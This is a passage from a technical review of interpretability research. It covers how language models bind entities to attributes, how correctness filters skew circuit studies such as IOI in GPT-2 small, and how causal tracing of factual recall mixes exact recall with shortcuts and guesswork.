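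Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the first story and patched in the activation from the last token of the second. When they patched any layer between 34 and 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but the wrong answer to both stories. This is hard to explain unless the patched activation carried something like "the first drink". When they patched after layer 56, the answer was "tea", so by then the model had already retrieved the word itself.

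This experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis but did not. However, its prompts covered a limited range. In a list of two pairs, every pair is either first or last, and a list of three has only one pair in the middle. If models can mark the ends of a list clearly but confuse places in the middle, position will look sufficient in lists this short.

The questions in Feng and Steinhardt's main tests and Prakash and colleagues' stories were also limited, since they asked about the last item in each group, such as the country or the drink. A language model reads from left to right, so each token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can store information about "Tim", which helps with "What does Tim love?", but the activations at "Tim" can't store information about "tea". The question "Who loves tea?" may therefore need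 a different method, which researchers will miss if they ask only about last items. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* lists as a limitation that it tested predicting the attribute from the entity but never the reverse.

There were earlier signs of a problem. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that the two 2024 studies had used lists of seven groups, and that position alone had predicted the models' behaviour poorly on those lists.

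### Prompts that separate three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed that models combine three ways of retrieving an item:

- The positional mechanism finds the place of the relevant group, such as "fourth", and returns the item from that place.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Tim", and returns the item bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer word, such as "tea". The model has to obtain this pointer earlier in its computation.

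On an ordinary question, all three return the same answer. Suppose the prompt is:

"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

The fourth group, the group containing "Tim" and a pointer to "tea" all lead to "tea". No number of correct answers to such questions could separate the mechanisms, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each prompt with a second one that uses the same words in different combinations:

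"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They then ran the model on the first prompt and patched in the last token's activation from the second, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. At that layer, the activation carries whatever the model uses to look the answer up. In the second prompt, the answer is "pie" and Ann is now the second person on the list, so each mechanism predicts a different result.

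| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | What it finds in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | nothing relevant | tea |

In the full dataset, the groups that the three mechanisms point to vary freely across the list, so position doesn't consistently favor any one mechanism.

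The design had one confound. A reflexive pointer would produce "pie," but "pie" is also the answer to the second prompt. If the model had already retrieved that answer by the patched layer, the patch would copy the word across, and the result would look like evidence for a reflexive mechanism even if the model had none.

To remove the confound, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food that does not appear in the first prompt. Copying a finished answer would still produce "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. When they patched the chosen layer, the model did not answer "cod".

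This left the possibility that the model avoids answers that are missing from its prompt. To test this, they patched the next layer, where retrieval has already happened, and the model did give the foreign answer. The patch at the earlier layer must therefore have carried a pointer rather than the word itself. They also blocked attention to the answer word in the first prompt and got the same pattern, in which patching the pointer at the earlier layer failed and patching the retrieved word at the later layer worked.

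### What longer lists showed

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. When the patch pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction, and others matched none of the three. These unexplained answers became rarer with distance from the group that the positional mechanism pointed to, as if the model encoded position only approximately.

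Position therefore matters more in the middle than the figure of 20% suggests, because a near miss is also a sign of positional retrieval. The figure comes from patching that sets the three mechanisms against one another, so it doesn't measure how often models answer ordinary questions by position. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same answer as one of the others, the model consistently gave that answer.

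The mechanism also depended on the item's position in its group. In groups of three items, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism for the first item, on the lexical mechanism for the last, and on both for the middle one. This is what one would expect if left-to-right reading makes the lexical mechanism unavailable for earlier items.

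Lists with more groups also contain more text, so text length might have been the real cause. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to lists of 3 to 19 groups until those lists were as long as the 20-group lists. The results shifted slightly but still depended mainly on the number of groups.

The nine models tested were all released in 2024, came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model showed the same broad pattern on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested on all ten tasks, which ranged from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries. The claim of nine models and ten tasks is accurate, but most of the 90 combinations remain untested.

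### A combined model of retrieval

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that predicts how likely the model is to pick each group on the list after patching:

score(i) = w_pos × bell(i, i_P) + w_lex[i_L] × (1 if i = i_L, otherwise 0) + w_ref[i_R] × (1 if i = i_R, otherwise 0)

Here i is a group on the list, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the example above, they are 2, 1 and 3. The "bell" term is a normal curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism favours i_P and nearby groups. The curve's width varies along the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single group. The weights w set the strength of each term, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary along the list.

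A list of 20 has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of the three places. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patching experiments for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing. They scored each prediction by how closely it matched the model's actual probabilities, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The columns below give the scores for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, by the item the question asked for.

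| Account of retrieval | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, with blurred position | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

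The full formula averages 0.95 on a measure of how similar two sets of probabilities are. The claim that it agrees with the model's predictions 95% of the time comes from this average, which does not mean that the formula picks the model's answer in 95% of cases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues set out to correct an account based only on exact position, which does worse than giving every group the same probability. An exact rule puts all its probability on one position, so it scores badly when the model picks a neighbouring one. This comparison makes the new account look somewhat better than it is, because a large part of the gain comes from blurring the position. The same blurred position alone already averages about 0.76. On Qwen2.5 7B, blurred position alone scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on the music task, against 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula.

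The individual rows give stronger evidence for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Removing the lexical term hardly changes the score for first items but lowers it from 0.94 to 0.75 for last items, and removing the reflexive term has the reverse effect. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. The formula's many parameters, 44 for a list of 20 items, help it fit, but it was fitted to about 5,600 combinations and tested on others.

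The test combinations still came from the same template, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the text as well. Randomly varying the wording of each group, with 12 phrasings per task, did not change the pattern. Inserting filler sentences between the groups changed little, even when the text became ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information became so blurred that it revealed almost nothing about the first half of the list except the first group.

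*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) later reviewed all three as known binding mechanisms, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reused the paired prompts to compare models that encode word positions differently.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found another sign of blurred position. When a text described someone removing an object from a box, the scores of objects in other boxes also fell, by an amount that depended on where those boxes appeared in the text. This dependence on position was much weaker or absent when the prompt began with two worked examples. The mechanism may therefore vary with the format of the prompt, which tests with longer lists do not vary.

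### Breaking an assumption and raising the difficulty

The IOI and binding studies both relied on prompts that were too uniform, but different changes exposed the problem in each. For IOI, Nainani and colleagues broke an assumption of the algorithm. The rule "remove all names that are duplicated" works only if exactly one of the two names occurs once, which is clear from its wording. Adding a few words to a prompt can leave the rule with no answer, and the model's output on that prompt is already evidence of whether the model follows the rule.

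No prompt breaks a hidden assumption in the positional account of binding, because its rule, "find the group's place and return the item there", gives the right answer for a list of any length. Longer lists only make the rule harder for a model to carry out, so a researcher would have to suspect that the model tracks position less accurately in them. Even then, the model's answers would not show which mechanism it used, because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms give the same answers. The longer lists became informative only in combination with the paired prompts.

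The two corrections also differ in how much of the original account they leave intact. For binding, the earlier result holds over a narrower range. Position does control retrieval at the ends of a list, and both items in a two-item list are at an end. For IOI, the list of heads still holds, but the algorithm has to change even for sentences only three words longer than the original ones. Nainani and colleagues did not propose a replacement algorithm.

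Gur-Arieh and colleagues could propose one partly because they recorded the answers that matched none of their three predictions as a separate category and looked at where those answers fell on the list. Had they counted only the three predicted answers, they would have missed the near misses, which are the evidence that the model represents position imprecisely.

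## Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly

Gur-Arieh and colleagues learned from answers that matched none of their predictions. In many studies, researchers never examine such answers because they first apply a correctness filter, which discards every prompt the model gets wrong.

### Who applies it, and why

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. They "retain only operand pairs that the model answers correctly", so that the later analysis isolates the circuits behind successful arithmetic. For each operation and format, they usually kept 200 prompts, using half to find the neurons and half to test them. They cite Wang and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* as a precedent, although that paper averaged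 over all its prompts.

Naganna and colleagues later returned to the failures. They took sums that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share one circuit and that the failures come from its activations. However, they had chosen the neurons using only successes. In the layers they patched, a simple classifier can already recover the answer from the activations at the last token, so the patch may have copied over a finished answer, which would not explain why the failed run went wrong.

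*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, applies the filter in one of its two parts. The first part compares methods for finding circuits, and the researchers report no filter for it. The second part tests whether a step of a hypothesized algorithm, such as "find the position of the correct option", corresponds to particular activations in the model. For this part, they drop every example in which the model answers wrongly on the original prompt or on any altered prompt that supplies activations. They suggest that later versions might also explain the model's failures.

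Requiring the model to answer both prompts in a pair correctly can remove a lot of data. On the benchmark's easier school science questions, Gemma-2 2B answered 79% of the originals correctly, but only 55% of the versions with both the order and the letters of the options changed. So at least 45% of the pairs that use those versions fail the filter.

The general argument for accepting this loss is that explaining how a model succeeds requires examples of it succeeding. Another reason is the benchmark's scoring, which compares the patched model's output with the output the algorithm predicts. If the model was already wrong before patching, a mismatch does not show that the researchers looked for the step in the wrong place.

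The algorithm proposed for the multiple-choice questions always picks the correct option, so every prompt that the filter removes is one on which the algorithm and the model disagree even without an intervention. A high score on the remaining prompts therefore supports a claim only about the questions that the model gets right.

### How the filter changes the mix of mechanisms

Suppose that a model uses mechanism m on a share π_m of all prompts, and that its accuracy on those prompts is a_m. By Bayes' theorem, the share of m among the correctly answered prompts is

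share of m after filtering = a_m π_m / Σ a_k π_k

The sum runs over all the mechanisms k and equals the model's overall accuracy.

As an example, take a model that recalls a stored fact on 30% of prompts and is right on 95% of them. On the other 70% it uses a shortcut, such as guessing from a familiar word, and is right on 25%. For 1,000 prompts, the numbers are:

| Mechanism | All prompts | Kept by the filter | Discarded |
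|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 300 (30%) | 285 (62%) | 15 (3%) |
| Shortcut | 700 (70%) | 175 (38%) | 525 (97%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 540 |

The model uses recall less often than the shortcut, but recall accounts for most of the filtered set. A circuit study that averaged over the 460 remaining prompts would mainly describe recall, and the prompts that show the shortcut most clearly would be among the 540 discarded. The filter also does not isolate recall, because the shortcut produces 38% of the correct answers. Factual prompts have the same problem.

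Filtering multiplies a mechanism's share by its accuracy divided by the overall accuracy, so no share can grow by more than a factor of one over the overall accuracy. That limit is about 2.2 in the example. For a model that is right 99% of the time, it is about 1.01, so the mix of mechanisms hardly changes. The distortion can therefore be greatest on tasks the model often fails, which is also where researchers have most reason to filter. At any overall accuracy, filtering removes every example of a mechanism that always gives the wrong answer.

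Researchers could reverse the calculation if they knew how accurate each mechanism was, but to measure that they would have to know which mechanism produced each failure. The formula also assumes that the model uses one mechanism per prompt. When several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, as in the binding experiments, the filter keeps the prompts on which their combined effect happens to be right.

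### Testing circuits on the model's errors

If a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour, it should make the model's mistakes as well as give its correct answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by comparing the circuit's answer with the model's answer on each prompt. An answer here is the highest-scoring entry in a fixed list of candidates, which for IOI contains only the two names. They define two measures:

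- **Correct agreement** is the share of prompts answered correctly by the model on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- **Error agreement** is the share of prompts answered wrongly by the model on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

For error agreement, a circuit counts as disagreeing with the model if it makes a different mistake or gives the right answer where the model fails. Error agreement can't be calculated after a correctness filter, because the filter removes all the model's errors.

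On 100,000 IOI prompts built from the standard templates, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct prompts, weighting the results to correct for the sampling. One circuit was Wang and colleagues' set of 26 heads. Automated methods produced the other three: ACDC, EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning, which trains a set of switches to decide which connections to keep. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the results were:

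| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit scores nearly perfectly on faithfulness, but it gives the correct answer on about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong. Overall agreement also hides this problem because the model so rarely errs. Weighting the two agreement figures by how often the model is right and wrong gives the manual circuit an overall agreement of about 98.8%. A rule that always named the recipient would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts.

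The results also depend on the type of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a three-name sentence instead of averages, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2%. Error agreement may therefore have risen partly because the circuit became noisier and made more mistakes of every kind.

Not every circuit shows this gap. Zhang and colleagues also studied a small four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates. The model was wrong on 35% of the test prompts. Under mean ablation, a circuit of eight heads that earlier researchers had found by hand matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit of 500 connections matched slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

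### The gap remains when the search includes errors

The correctness filter cannot be the only cause of these gaps, because the automated searches did not use it. The model answered 135 of the 13,000 IOI search prompts incorrectly. The search methods were also designed to match the model's full output probabilities, whether or not the model was right.

The 135 errors are only about 1% of the prompts, so the search might have had too few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues checked this with tasks from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which models fail more often. Across six combinations of task and model, covering school science questions and subtraction, errors made up 4.9% to 41.1% of the prompts available to the search. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 430 of 1,119 prompts, or 38.4%. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's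 correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors. Zhang and colleagues left out addition and a simpler multiple-choice task because the models made only seven and five errors on them, too few for a reliable estimate.

In a follow-up on IOI with ACDC, they gave errors more influence by weighting them to make up half of the quantity the search tried to minimise. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2 small's natural error rate, this would mean reproducing about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers per 100,000 prompts. Searching on 500 different errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

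Another possible explanation is that when the model makes an error, it only narrowly prefers the wrong answer. A small change in the scores could then reverse its choice, but would not reverse a confident correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a prompt the model answered correctly, matching the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates to within 0.1 logits.

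Matching removed some of the gaps between correct answers and errors. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all the correct answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at several circuit sizes.

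On IOI, every gap between correct answers and errors remained when the two had similar margins. The manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the model's close correct answers and 14.8% of its errors with similar margins. Narrow margins therefore explain little of the circuit's failure on errors, and it seems to lack something that pushes the full model towards the giver's name.

A simple bias could also push a circuit toward the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues raised error agreement on IOI by replacing the omitted activations with values from error prompts, but adding a constant to the score of the giver's name reproduced at least as many errors. Higher error agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that a circuit has gained the right component.

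### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that the manual circuit had left out. Starting from the circuit's 26 heads, they repeatedly added heads at particular positions in the sentence. Each addition scored higher if it reproduced the model's errors and lower if it spoiled correct answers or made the circuit larger. They searched 3,574 possible additions and selected 63.

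The extended circuit was then tested on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. It gave the same answer as the model on 75.1% of those errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, and on 98.93% of the prompts the model got right, down from 99.34%. In total, it reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers than the original circuit.

Two controls make a trivial explanation unlikely. Random extensions of the same structure reached between 17% and 41% error agreement, with a median of 29%. A constant bias towards the giver's name, tuned to lose the same number of correct answers, reached 20%. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell somewhat more, by 0.85 percentage points, which exceeded the researchers' limit of 0.5 points. The extension is also large, with 63 additions to the original 26 heads.

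Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two influences that the original circuit lacked. One example prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Courtney". Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, here "bone". This changes the signal from the S-Inhibition heads, which normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Patching only the changed signal into the original circuit reproduced the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

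To test whether the object mattered, they replaced the information the added heads read from the object word with information from the same sentence when the object was "snack". This restored the correct answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement while holding the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the S-Inhibition heads, though the experiment does not show which property of the word is responsible.

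The second influence comes from five heads in the first layer. They change how the model represents the recipient's name, which makes the name harder for the Name Movers to retrieve. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results count against "drop duplicated names" in a way that correct answers could not. None of the rules proposed for IOI gives the object any role, so on the ordinary templates they all predict the same answer whether John gives away a bone or a snack. The errors show that the model's choice of name sometimes depends on the object. However, the tracing covers only the errors that the extended circuit reproduced, about 61% of those in the test set. This is another selection on the outcome, and the 56 errors that the extended circuit still missed may have other causes.

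### When the object is "the keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a much larger effect of the object. GPT-2 small failed on 61 of 300 IOI prompts built with eight possible objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave away "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

Filtering this dataset for correct answers would leave 239 prompts, only three of which mention keys. The share of prompts that mention keys would fall from 15% to about 1%, so a researcher using the filtered set would be unlikely to notice that the object matters.

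The study looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by the kinds of text that activate it. Of the 24,576 features in layer 8, the one that best separated failures from successes was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys, and on average it was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. This suggested that GPT-2 small was confusing door keys with encryption keys, and that the confusion disrupted its choice of name.

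Three checks failed to support that explanation:

- Removing the feature from the model's activations did not repair the failures. Accuracy on the prompts about keys went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 best features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.929 and 0.927.
- In five runs with differently generated prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but this feature came out on top only once.

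The word's effect is therefore robust, but its cause inside the model is still unknown. The ablation covered only one feature in one layer, so the cause could lie earlier in the model or be spread over several features.

The study also scored the model differently than Zhang and colleagues did. It counted a failure whenever the first word the model generated was not the recipient's name. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would therefore fail even if it did not prefer the giver's name. So the 93.3% is not evidence that keys make GPT-2 small confuse the two people, and the failures may have little in common with the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced.

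### One model, one task, several accuracies

The choice of scoring also explains much of the disagreement over how well GPT-2 small performs IOI. The lowest figures come from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), which compares circuits in three larger models and reports that GPT-2 small "does not solve IOI".

| Study | Prompts | Recipient's name scores above the giver's | Recipient's name is the model's first choice |
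|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | 99.3% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | 99.1% | – |
| Mueller and colleagues | 1,000 from an enlarged set of templates and words | 100% | 92% |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | 300 from four templates, with eight objects | – | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 from one template | 57% | 13% |

The last column uses the stricter test, because the recipient's name must also score higher than words such as "the" and "his". Mueller and colleagues applied both rules to the same prompts, and GPT-2 small's accuracy was 100% under the looser rule and 92% under the stricter one.

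Differences in the prompts explain most of the drop from 92% to 79.7%. Without the sentences about keys, accuracy in the 300-prompt study would have been 92.5% (236 of 255), almost the same as Mueller and colleagues' figure. The match may be partly luck, since the two studies used different templates and words. Randomly resampling the 300 prompts also gave accuracies between 79.7% and 85.7%.

Neither explanation accounts for Xu's results. GPT-2 small's 57% also comes from comparing two names, so it should be close to the 99% that other studies found. Xu's template, "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to", is an ordinary IOI sentence, with both name orders equally common. The three larger models preferred the right name on at least 99.6% of the same prompts. Xu made sure that every word was a single token for those three models but did not check this for GPT-2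 small, whose tokenizer might split some of the words. The paper doesn't explain the low score, and nobody has tested whether tokenization is the cause. Since three results on the same comparison contradict the 57%, a difference in the set-up is a more likely cause than an inability of GPT-2 small.

Which prompts a correctness filter removes also depends on the scoring rule. Llama-3.1 8B ranked the right name above the other name on 100% of Mueller and colleagues' IOI prompts, to the nearest percent, but the right name was its top prediction on only 71%. A filter that compares the two names would keep nearly the whole dataset. A filter that requires the right name to be the top prediction would discard 29% of it, even though the model ranked the two names correctly on nearly all of the discarded prompts.

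## Correct answers reached in different ways: factual recall

A language model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace during training, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden. Both routes give the correct answer, so a correctness filter keeps the prompt in either case. Researchers who use the filtered prompts to study how models recall facts have already assumed that recall produced the answers. The best-known work on where language models store facts makes this assumption.

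### Tracing facts through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, that matter most when it completes a factual sentence. They developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with random noise instead of swapping in a different prompt. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", but adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name makes that answer much less likely. The researchers then restored some of the activations from the original run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, those activations matter for the answer.

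Across 1,000 facts, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% without noise and 8.5% with it. Restoring the model's state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability with noise by 8.7 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP layers and attention layers separately, about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the same token, restoring MLP layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 points and restoring attention layers by 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts and recall them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

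They supported this claim by editing the weights of one such layer to insert a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing only very weakly predicts which layers can be edited successfully. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the original fact in that layer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact gets from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They blocked the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens over several neighbouring layers, a method they call attention knockout. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention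 to the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes recall in three steps. Early MLP layers first add many facts about the subject to the activations at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads use the relation to pick out the right fact about the subject.

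### What the "known" prompts contain

Both studies took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built, and both used only prompts that the model answers correctly. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each sentence freely. If it named the correct answer before any other capitalised word, they kept the text up to the answer as a prompt for a "known" fact, so GPT-2 XL wrote part of some prompts. They averaged their traces over 1,000 of these prompts, chosen at random. Geva and colleagues used the same procedure to obtain 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL.

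Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 known prompts for signs that the model could have answered without knowing the fact. They looked for three kinds of shortcut:

- To detect prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word like "he" or "it" and checked whether the model's answer was still among its ten most likely predictions.
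- To detect name bias, they gave the model the subject's name and asked for a city or country where that name is common. They flagged the prompt if the original answer was among the top ten.
- To detect lexical overlap, they checked whether the answer already appeared in the subject's name. They found no such case in CounterFact.

They flagged 510 prompts (42%), 335 of them for prompt bias alone, 155 for name bias alone, and 20 for both. They also estimated whether GPT-2 XL was likely to have memorised each fact, using the subject's 2019 Wikipedia page views to measure its popularity.

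| Subject's popularity | Possible shortcut | No shortcut found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 page views | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| More than 1,000 page views | 338 | 478 | 816 |

These rows cover 1,181 prompts, and the other 28 apparently have no popularity score. About 478 prompts, or 40% of the full set, have a popular subject and no detected shortcut, so they are the best candidates for exact recall. Some of the correct answers may still be lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues identify guesses by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes, but CounterFact has only one wording per fact.

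The figure of 510 is also uncertain, because the filters show that a shortcut was available but not that the model used it. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could check, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its counts). A model that knows a famous person's nationality might use that knowledge to answer the question about the name, and the filter would then flag recall as bias.

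Some prompts clearly give the answer away, partly because the model wrote them. For example, "[Name] professionally plays the sport of ice" leads to "hockey" whoever the person is. Eight prompts contain the word "not", such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" counts as correct although the completed sentence is false. Adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely for 22 prompts, 18 of which were also flagged for prompt bias.

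Meng and colleagues noticed some irregular cases. In a sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name instead of the last. In another example, the model had little confidence in its answer and no group of MLP layers on the subject's name stood out. They suggested that the model had guessed from the word "performing" that the person played the piano.

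### Four sets of prompts

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets, called PRISM, to study each way of answering separately. They sorted the model's predictions by three criteria. The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all, for example by answering a question about a birthplace with a place rather than a word like "the". The second is whether the prediction is confident, meaning it is among the top three for at least five rewordings of the question. The third is whether the model could have relied on a shortcut instead of memory.

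These criteria define four scenarios. For GPT-2 XL, the sets are:

| Scenario | Source of the prompts | Example and prediction | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Facts about obscure subjects, where a prediction appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | 3,282 |
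| Heuristics recall | Invented names, where a confident prediction matches exactly one type of shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 |
| Exact fact recall | Facts about popular subjects, where the prediction is confident and correct and matches no shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

The facts cover seven relations, such as place of birth and country of citizenship, each with at least five wordings. To get clean examples of each scenario, Saynova and colleagues left out unclear cases, such as an answer that appears for three wordings.

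Only the exact-recall set requires a correct answer. Sonar Kollektiv in fact originated in Berlin, and a question about an invented person has no right answer. The researchers can therefore study shortcuts without selecting only the prompts on which those shortcuts give correct answers. In this respect the guesswork and heuristics sets differ from the known CounterFact prompts, all of which the model answers correctly.

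### One pattern from a mixture

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each set. They divided each effect by the drop in probability that the noise caused. If noise lowers an answer's probability from 30% to 10% and restoring an activation brings it back to 20%, the normalised effect is 0.5. Each prompt then counts about equally, however confident the model was.

On exact-recall prompts, the effect peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, as Meng and colleagues had found. For generic text and guesswork, the decisive activations were instead in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no single position was decisive, though the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text.

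They then combined 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristics and 330 guesswork prompts. The average trace of this mixture again pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as in the original study, although 67% of the prompts do not show that pattern on their own.

Suppose, for example, that 33% of the prompts are exact-recall prompts, and that restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 60% of the lost probability on those and 10% on the others. The average over all prompts is 0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 27%. This can still be the highest value on the subject's name if the other prompts have no strong effect there.

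Without normalisation, exact recall has even more weight in the average. An answer whose probability falls from 50% to 10% can contribute up to 40 percentage points, while one that falls from 4% to 1% can contribute only 3. Saynova and colleagues compared the two calculations and found a weaker peak in the normalised version. They suggest that a difference between the two can reveal that a dataset mixes several scenarios.

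The experiment shows that the average trace looks much the same whether all the prompts involve recall or only a third of them do, but it does not prove that the CounterFact prompts are such a mixture. The original pattern is evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls some facts through its middle MLP layers, but it cannot show how many of the model's correct answers are produced that way. The same problem arises when researchers look for one circuit across a dataset that calls on several mechanisms.

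### How much of the earlier account holds up

The results on exact recall support Meng and colleagues' main claim. Saynova and colleagues chose those prompts using the model's answers and Wikipedia page views, not the model's activations, so causal tracing could have failed to find the peak. As the claim predicts, the peak is absent for generic text, which requires no stored fact.

The results for Geva and colleagues' account are mixed. Saynova and colleagues repeated the attention-knockout experiment and examined its conclusions that information from the subject is critical in the middle-to-upper layers and that information from the other tokens is critical earlier.

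| Prompts | Fall in probability when the subject is blocked | Fall when the other tokens are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, in the study by Geva and colleagues | up to 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
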